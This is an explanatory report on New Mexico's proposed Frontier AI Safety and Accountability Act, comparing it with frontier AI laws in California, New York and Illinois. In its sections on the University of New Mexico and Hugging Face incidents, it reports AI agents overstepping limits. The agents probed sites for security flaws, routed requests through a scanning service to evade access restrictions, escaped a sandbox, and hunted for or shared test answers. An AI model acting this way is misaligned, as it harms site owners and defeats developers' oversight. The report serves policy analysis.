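# New Mexico's proposed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Safety and Accountability Act

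## What did New Mexico officials propose, and which state laws came before it?

New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez and state Representative Linda Serrato plan to bring the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Safety and Accountability Act before the state legislature in 2027. The bill would place duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and on the data centers that supply those companies with computing power. Torrez and Serrato announced the plan on October 1, 2026, at the state capitol in Santa Fe. By then, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws covering the same AI companies.

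No text of the bill appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the legislative session does not open until January. The only sources for the bill's content are press accounts of the news conference. The fullest is *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push*, from KANW, a public radio station in Albuquerque. Torrez told reporters that the framework would likely change as the technology advances.

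### The announcement of October 1

Torrez heads the New Mexico Department of Justice (NMDOJ) and has a record of suing technology companies. Earlier in 2026, a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million. The department had argued that Meta misled the public about child exploitation and harm to mental health (KANW, *New Mexico Democrats propose revamped consumer protection, digital safety laws*, 2026). Serrato, a Democrat from Santa Fe, convenes a yearly summit on AI and possible laws to govern it.

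The two have worked on AI legislation before. In January 2026 they proposed a bill after the arrest of a New Mexico man for using AI to create child sexual abuse material, according to KUNM's *New legislation backed by NM Attorney General would create new penalties* (2026). Their effort that session to restrict deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and other AI content failed. On September 23, eight days before the frontier announcement, they presented two more bills for the 2027 session. A Consumer Protection and Fair Pricing Act would raise the penalties in the state's consumer law, and an Online Safety and Accountability Act would regulate online content aimed at children, including AI companion chatbots. The officials presented the second bill separately from the frontier bill, although both titles end in "Safety and Accountability Act" and the frontier bill's enforcement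 office would also have "Online Safety" in its name.

The frontier bill was prompted by an incident in May 2026, when AI agents attributed to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried and failed to get into a digital library of the University of New Mexico (UNM). KANW's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the university found no evidence of compromised systems or data. On October 1, the officials stressed that neither the university nor the NMDOJ knew of the attempt until a New York Times article appeared four months later. Serrato argued that companies must be required to report such events immediately so that the state can prevent further damage.

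Their other reason was that the federal government had not acted. Torrez said he would love to see the federal government and the president take the matter seriously, but that this was not happening. In a January 2026 newspaper column, well before anyone in the state knew about the library, he had already cited "federal inaction" as a reason for New Mexico to write its own AI rules.

As KANW reported them, the provisions are these:

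- A new Office of Online Safety Monitor inside the NMDOJ would enforce the law.
- Large AI companies would submit their own risk assessments to that office 30 days before they start training a frontier model.
- The companies would report a loss-of-control incident, roughly an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, within 24 hours.
- Owners of data centers in New Mexico would alert the state if they detect "anomalous" usage by their AI customers, under threat of financial penalties.
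- The NMDOJ could impose civil penalties for violations, and could recover what the state spends on responding to a "critical safety incident" that a company caused.

### The vocabulary of the bill

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets these numbers through a training run, in which computers pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve the outputs. For the largest models, this can take many thousands of specialized chips and last weeks or months. The "training exercise" in the press reports presumably means a training run. Developers usually then train the same model further, through fine-tuning on narrower material and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces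 answers or actions and the training process reinforces those that score well.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. KANW reports the bill's definition only as the most cutting-edge version of the technology, which is too vague for a company to tell whether the law would apply to it. The three existing state laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many, so developers can reach the threshold only by running many chips in parallel. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

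An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves the user to decide what to do next, an agent takes the next step itself, often with nobody watching. This is how an agent came to look for a way into a university library's computer systems, though nobody at the university, and perhaps nobody at its developer, intended it.

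A risk assessment is a developer's written account of the harms a model could cause and the measures against them. It might cover whether the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, or whether it could break into computer systems unsupervised. Under the New Mexico plan, as under the existing laws, the state would start from the company's own judgment of its product.

### California's SB 53

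California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish how they handle the gravest risks, follow what they publish, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. It does not require a model to pass a test or get official approval before release. The legislature explained why in its findings, which appear in the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies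 behind the frontier.

The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report what the law calls "critical safety incidents." Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

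Those duties revolve around "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must concern a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
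- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it manages such risks. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as the model getting around oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and mitigations, but it must then comply with its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The duty to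 comply is probably the most consequential part of the design, because it lets the attorney general enforce promises that the developer could once have dropped quietly.

The transparency report is a separate document that covers one model and is due when the developer deploys that model, meaning makes it available to third parties. Every frontier developer must include its website, a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The law accepts "system cards", the technical documents that accompany a release, in which developers already publish much of this information.

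The law doesn't require a transparency report for a model that a company trains and uses only internally. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years.

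SB 53 does not require an audit or other independent check of whether a company follows its framework, though the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk. The law relies more on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once the employee has shown that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by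 clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Only the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents is covered. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In December 2026 it is the only one of the three laws in force.

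### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. A 2026 amending bill, S.8828, repealed the article that the original act had added to state law and replaced it with a new one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text, which follows California's law closely, often word for word. The two laws share the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects of the framework and the contents of the transparency report.

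New York's law differs from California's mostly in administration. New York creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office, and they pay its costs in proportionate shares. The statement covers the developer's identity, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not the model's risks. The developer renews it every two years or when the facts change. The office can write rules, and it may consider reporting requirements beyond those in the statute. California's emergency office has no comparably broad power.

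New York's act also differs from California's in smaller ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. It is unclear how much weight a court would give that difference. The New York act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities there for their academic research on AI. It has no audit requirement and, unlike California's law, no whistleblower section. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

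### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The enacted text again uses California's definitions. It borrows New York's disclosure statement, which Illinois filers must renew every year, and New York's charge for administrative costs. Its whistleblower section covers the same small class of employees as California's and includes the same anonymous channel, but omits California's provisions on attorney's fees, injunctions and the burden of proof.

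The act adds an audit requirement that has no analog in California or New York, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the act's framework and transparency requirements, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

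An audit of this kind tests whether a company did what the act and its own framework required, not whether the model is safe, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass it. Still, it closes a gap in the California and New York laws, under which the state learns of a lapse mainly from the company's own filings or, in California, from an employee who reports it.

Illinois's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), but its framework and audit requirements do not begin until January 1, 2028. The duty to publish transparency reports has no later start date, so during 2027 a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice California's law already requires one.

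### One template in three states

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, amended 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same threshold, with a link to New York | Same threshold |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
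| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency report at deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |

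Lawyers who advise the industry see the three laws as versions of a single text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model for regulating frontier developers, and DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audits. This similarity is commercially useful because a developer that complies with one state's law has done most of the work of complying with the next. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI, whose agents prompted the New Mexico bill, has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

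The template also has defenders outside the industry. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three laws, argues that lawmakers should begin with mandatory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A fourth state, Connecticut, has adopted one part of the template. Its wide-ranging AI law of May 27, 2026 includes whistleblower protections for frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026).

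### "Similar" and "nation-leading"

Torrez and Serrato said their plan is similar to measures in California and New York and draws on experts they consulted at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Stanford. They also described it as nation-leading, and Torrez spoke of New Mexico "leading on the outer edge of a regulatory framework". The plan can be both similar to other states' measures and nation-leading, because the two descriptions fit different parts of it.

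Several of the reported duties have a counterpart in the enacted laws:

- **Incident reports.** All three states require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, though the deadlines and the definitions differ from what New Mexico has announced.
- **Civil penalties.** All three attorneys general can seek them in court.
- **A dedicated office.** New York has one, in its financial regulator. California and Illinois use their existing emergency management agencies.
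- **Risk assessments for the state.** All three require large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and to publish summaries for each new model.

Others appear to be new:

- **A filing before training.** None of the three laws requires a developer to submit a risk assessment before a training run begins, let alone 30 days before. New York and Illinois do bar large developers from developing a model in the state without a disclosure statement on file, but that statement concerns ownership and contacts.
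- **Alerts from data centers.** The three laws bind the companies that train models and place no reporting duty on the owners of the buildings and machines.
- **Recovery of response costs.** New York and Illinois charge developers for running the regulatory program. No provision in the three laws specifically lets the state bill a company for the cost of responding to an incident.

KANW's report of the announcement doesn't mention a published framework, transparency reports, audits or whistleblower protections, which make up most of the existing laws. The bill may well contain some of these, since the officials named California and New York as models. Leaving them out of a short news report is weak evidence that the bill omits them too.

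## What happened at the University of New Mexico?

On May 25 and 26, 2026, AI agents tried to fetch an old photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library. Their ordinary requests failed, so they sent seven more that tested the website for security flaws. None of the seven appears to have worked. The research lab Transluce made the attempt public on September 23.

### The Valmora photograph

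The photograph shows a historic tuberculosis treatment center and belongs to the library's Valmora collection, according to KANW. Valmora was a sanatorium in northeastern New Mexico. An outside company hosts the collection for the university.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) give the main account of the attempt in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, which Transluce published. They describe the agents' work as mundane data retrieval unrelated to cybersecurity. In this kind of task, an agent receives a question and searches the web for the answer. The question that led to the Valmora photograph is not public.

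A week later, much the same team reported a probable source for a similar case in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They examined more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on June 17. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's test of how well models find things on the web. The question was which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment. An obscure picture of a sanatorium would suit such a test. If the developer scores only the final answer, an agent that stops at an error message gets no credit, which may be why these agents kept going.

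At the library, the agents first requested the photograph in the normal way and began probing only when that failed. A probe here is a request written so that a site with a particular flaw responds differently from a site without it. Mint reported seven probes in *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. That is very few for an attack, and Cable and colleagues call the observed activity minor.

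They found the same escalation in two other places. On May 28, agents made a dozen exploit attempts against Data USA, a site that republishes US government statistics, after earlier queries produced errors. On June 20 and 21, agents looking for pharmaceutical data ran into a firewall at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. They then fetched the file from a server the agency used for unreleased work. The file was public, but the agents had bypassed the site's bot controls to get it.

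It is unclear why the ordinary requests to the New Mexico library failed. Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026) calls the item a restricted record, while Transluce counts the library among "public data providers". Both descriptions could be right, since a library can show a collection to visitors and still block automated requests for its files.

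### How Transluce found the requests

Transluce had no access to the university's servers or to any AI company's logs. It worked from the public records of urlquery.net, a free service that checks whether a web address is dangerous. A user submits an address, and the service opens it in its own browser and publishes a report of what happened. People use it to avoid opening suspicious links themselves. An agent with restricted internet access can use the service as a go-between, because the service fetches the page and the agent only has to read the report.

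Each such request left a public record. Transluce collected records of about 30,000 requests, made between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents. The earliest clear case is from March 6, 2026, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onward use this last method.

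Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this over one or more training runs. The agents may only have been looking things up in November, but by March they were getting around access limits, and by May and June they were probing defenses. Cable and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. They are less confident that the November requests came from the same agents, and the trend is much shorter without those requests.

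The records contain the addresses that the agents submitted but not their instructions or reasoning, so the claim that they were doing an ordinary task is an inference from what they asked for. The inference is strong, because a hacker would be unlikely to want a sanatorium photograph. The records also omit anything the agents did by another route. Registered users of urlquery.net can make their scans private, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* recounts that on June 14 agents set up a disposable email address and tried to register. That was nearly three weeks after the attempt on the library, but Transluce could not rule out earlier private scans either.

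Working for the security company Asymmetric Security, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining the public evidence for *Rogue Agents Investigation*. They also found that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so nobody could use public information alone to rule out access to sensitive data. Their finding concerns the whole wave of activity, not the library in particular, but it means the true number of probes could be higher than the seven on record.

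### Were they OpenAI's agents?

New Mexico news outlets reported as fact that the agents belonged to OpenAI. KUNM, for example, said an OpenAI system "went rogue" in at least four instances, including the one at the university. Transluce was more careful, and its case for the library is weaker than its case for the other two sites.

In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Cable and colleagues compared the wiki activity with their scanning records and directly linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not claim a direct link for the University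 of New Mexico.

The evidence in their report linking the library probes to OpenAI is circumstantial. The wiki activity ran from May 24 to June 22, and the library probes took place on the second and third days of that period. In both cases, the agents used the same scanning service and behaved the same way when a request failed. Earlier research on the wiki had also found that agents interacted with the library's web domain, but it had not found that they tried to break in.

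This would not be enough on its own, because anyone can use urlquery.net, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also broken into outside systems in 2026. The follow-up report shows how Transluce grades its evidence. In the Department of Education case, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points fairly clearly to OpenAI. In a failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada, agents sought divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues would not confidently name OpenAI in that case, although the tactics and the period fit.

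OpenAI's own conduct is stronger evidence of whose agents were involved. A spokeswoman told the New York Times on September 23 that the company had contacted the university about the incident, KANW reported. She also described a "broader review" in which OpenAI was dealing with the most serious incidents first. A company has little reason to contact a university about someone else's agents, so the agents were very probably OpenAI's. OpenAI did not confirm this in the quoted statement, though it openly acknowledged its involvement in Australia. Torrez has since asked the company for documents on the incident, which could show whose agents they were.

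### An attempt, not a breach

Searchlight New Mexico's October 2 headline referred to a "UNM breach", but the summary published with the article describes an attempt. In security work, a breach means that someone gained access, and no one has produced evidence that the agents did.

Spokesperson Steven Carr said the internal investigation behind the university's denial included contact with the company that hosts the collection. This adds to Transluce's finding because the host can check the server that received the requests, whichever way they came, whereas Transluce could see only those that passed through one scanning service. Carr qualified the denial with "to date", and the university has not released the underlying logs, so "no known compromise" is the accurate phrase.

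A real break-in at the university, unrelated to the library, came five months later. Greig (2026) reported in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* that an October 26 cyberattack on the Health Sciences Center forced it to divert ambulances and cancel medical school classes. A ransomware gang, a group of human criminals who lock or steal data and demand payment to restore it or keep it private, claimed responsibility. The center said it paid nothing and had its facilities working again within days. A search for "UNM breach" now returns both events, but only the October attack did any known damage.

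### Who told the university?

The officials said the university and the NMDOJ first heard of the attempt from the New York Times. On the day Transluce published, OpenAI had told the newspaper that it had already reached out to the university. Both accounts may be true, although they appear to conflict.

OpenAI's statement, as reported, includes no date or recipient. It would be true even if OpenAI had sent the message only days before the article, or to an address that nobody was monitoring. OpenAI had just done something similar in Australia, where it notified the government of a June intrusion on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs benefit payments. If OpenAI notified the university in the same way, the university's leaders could honestly say that they first heard of the matter from a newspaper.

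In the week of the Transluce report, Torrez wrote to the university's chief information officer, Duane Arruti, to ask which systems or data had been at risk and whether OpenAI had contacted the university directly. Carr confirmed to reporters that the university was aware of the incident but did not say how it had found out.

The university may also have been a low priority for OpenAI. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of organizations, including some universities, about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, the company sends a notice when a model may have bypassed security controls, impaired an online service, or otherwise negatively affected someone else's site. Seven failed probes barely meet any of these criteria. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,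 acknowledged that the review was slower than the company would like and said that it was prioritizing cases by severity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Bots Access US Census Data, Company Alerts Dozens Of Organisations*.

That order makes sense for a company with huge activity logs to search, but it is less satisfactory for the target, which cannot check its systems for damage until it knows to look. Even on the interpretation most favorable to OpenAI, the people responsible for those systems received no warning until about four months after the event. Serrato's argument for a reporting duty rests on that delay, and it would hold even if the attempt did no harm.

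### What "went rogue" means here

As far as anyone can tell, the agents at the university were trying to get the photograph from beginning to end, and only their methods changed. Officials and reporters have said that an OpenAI system "went rogue" there, but nothing in the evidence supports the implication that it had purposes of its own.

Writers usually prefer the word "misaligned", but they define it differently. Fortune (2026) describes misalignment as a model autonomously choosing actions that its user does not intend or desire. The library case fits that definition if OpenAI did not want its agents to probe the site, and nobody has suggested that it did. The reporters Metz and Stone, writing about OpenAI in August 2026, explained the term as an AI subverting its instructions to pursue its own goals, which does not describe the library case. Some of the disagreement over whether these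 agents were "rogue" is therefore about definitions.

There is also a substantive disagreement, which began with a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Another article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had told those models to hack as part of a test and had deliberately removed their usual safety limits. On this view, the models were overzealous in doing an assigned job. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts several such mitigating facts but still argues that calling the event anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

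The library case was trivial next to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it lacks the best excuse for that break-in, which is that the agents had been set a hacking test. The library agents used hacking methods to finish a clerical task, a point Cable and colleagues emphasize. Better isolation of hacking tests will do much to solve the problem if agents probe for weaknesses only during those tests. But if they also do it when someone wants a photograph, the problem extends to every agent that can reach the web.

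Whether the agents were outside their developer's control is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not published the limits it set for them. Their use of a scanning service suggests that they may have been. Transluce and Asymmetric Security both concluded that the agents used outside services to get around restrictions on their own internet access. If so, the agents had already evaded one limit before they sent any probes, and a developer watching for that might have prevented the probes. Whether New Mexico's bill would have required OpenAI to report any of this depends on a definition that the officials have not released.

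### The incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia

Torrez said on October 1 that there had been "too many public revelations" in recent weeks and months. Most of these revelations concerned more serious events than the one at the library, above all the attack on Hugging Face, which Transluce dates to July 9 to 13. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox's one outside connection, got onto the open internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that the answers to the test might be stored there. They obtained three partial sets of answers to a different test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*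 (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it.

OpenAI's review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Citing that review, Metz and Stone reported that by May 26, models in OpenAI's hacking tests had reached the open web and an internal team had noticed. May 26 was also the second day of the probes at the New Mexico library. Nothing public connects the two events, and the agents at the library were doing a different kind of work. But the timing is relevant to a charge by Torrez and 24 other attorneys general, who wrote to congressional leaders in September that OpenAI knew what its agents could do and failed to monitor them adequately. The evidence for that charge comes from the Hugging Face incident. The date OpenAI first learned of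 the library probes is not public.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent did gain unauthorized access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, on June 18 while researching public spending on medicines. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds spending figures and similar data, and the government does not believe the agent reached any personal information. Albanese told Altman he was disappointed that OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to report the intrusion.

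KANW confused the Medicare portal incident with one two days later at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents obtained a public file. It attributed to Transluce a finding that the agents had hacked an Australian government website and "acquired health data". Transluce's finding was about the institute, while the news about the Medicare portal came from Albanese. As far as investigators have established, neither incident involved patients' records.

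OpenAI now explains these events in much the same way. It first treated the Hugging Face attack as a security failure, but *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it instead to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", a description that would also cover what happened at the library. The company expects its review of past activity to take months. It generally withholds the names of affected organizations when it judges that they need protection, and lets them decide whether to go public. If its agents tried to get into other systems in New Mexico, the state would have to learn of it from OpenAI, the target, or another group of outside researchers.

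## Which models would be covered, and what would developers file before training them?

Torrez and Serrato have not said how large a company or how advanced a model must be for the bill to apply. Taken literally, the definition KANW reported, "the most cutting-edge version of the technology", might cover only the world's best model at any given time. A developer would then need to know what its rivals were about to finish to tell whether its next model qualified. The filed bill will presumably be more precise.

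The bill would require a risk assessment 30 days before training starts, so a company would have to know whether the law covers a model before training it. This makes defining covered models harder for New Mexico's drafters than it was for California's.

### Ways to define a frontier model

Existing and proposed laws define their scope by compute, money, capability, or a combination of these. A compute threshold suits an early filing because a developer reserves chips and prepares data long before a large run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, already covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power as well as one that has used it.

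A revenue floor is even easier to apply, since the company only has to look at last year's accounts. The level is a political choice, and SB 53's sponsors raised its floor from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A revenue floor also misses a rich company that has nothing to sell yet. This may be why Anthropic's proposed federal rules, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover a developer of very large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

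Other bills set thresholds by spending instead of compute. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to a developer that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover a model if the computing power used to train it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and the model brings its developer at least $500 million a year. A federal agency would revise the threshold every year.

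Legislators worry about what a model can do, and a capability test measures that most directly. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 told federal agencies to devise a classified benchmarking process for identifying the models that need review. But nobody can benchmark a model before it is at least partly trained, and New Mexico would also need its own testers or access to someone else's results. A definition that has to work 30 days before training must therefore rest mainly on planned compute and company size. A capability test could still bring in a model later if it turned out stronger than its developer had planned.

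California's recommendations may help New Mexico define which models to cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check that it applies. The first recommendations are due just before New Mexico's legislative session opens.

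### What the usual threshold catches

A rule of thumb gives the number of operations in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 arises because each parameter is used in about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

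Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26

This is just above the threshold of 10^26 in the three existing state laws. A second developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is a little over a third of the threshold. The state laws also count later reinforcement learning, but the second developer would have to use another 6.4 × 10^25 operations for it, nearly 1.8 times the original run, before the model crossed the threshold.

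The formula measures only the amount of computation used in training, so the smaller model could be the more capable one if it had better data or training methods. Something similar has already happened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan has the actual figures, which outsiders had tended to overestimate. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

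The state laws almost certainly still cover Anthropic as a company. One model above the threshold is enough, and "most" implies that at least one Claude model was above it. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that the models above it were the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new "frontier model" and incident reports concerning the developer's "frontier models". A Claude model below the compute threshold is exempt from both duties, even though the law covers Anthropic. If such a model causes a critical safety incident, the statute encourages a report but does not require one. This exclusion was deliberate, as the Assembly analysis lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill.

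If New Mexico copied the 10^26 rule, Anthropic would file before training its largest models but could train others, including some at the frontier, without telling the state. That would fit poorly with a definition based on the "most cutting-edge" technology.

Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Both models in the calculation above would then be covered. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. He also said, according to the same report, that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim is uncertain because the models in that incident were OpenAI's, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not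 know other developers' training figures.

The threshold has missed models from other companies too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, although US government testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that compute-based rules could mislabel harmless systems as well as overlook smaller risky ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. A threshold of 10^25 would mislabel more harmless systems but overlook fewer risky ones. Adding a revenue floor would limit the extra paperwork to companies that can afford it, and 10^25 seems the better choice for a state that wants to hear about frontier models before they exist.

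Choosing a number would still leave two gaps. The officials have not said what would connect a training run in another state to New Mexico. The published accounts of the university incident also do not name the model behind the agents, so nobody outside its developer can say whether any of these definitions would have covered it.

### The filing before training

KANW only outlines the procedure. A company would file the assessment with the new monitoring office in the NMDOJ, and would have to do so by May 2 if it wanted to start training on June 1.

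The reported provisions do not say what the assessment must contain. On May 2 there would be no model to test, so the document would have to consist of plans and forecasts. It could reasonably cover:

- the planned compute, the main sources of data and the kinds of tasks the developer will use in reinforcement learning;
- what the developer's previous model could do, and what it expects of the new one;
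- the dangerous capabilities it will test for during training, and the results that would make it stop or add safeguards;
- how it will protect the weights from theft, restrict the model's access to the internet and monitor what its agents do.

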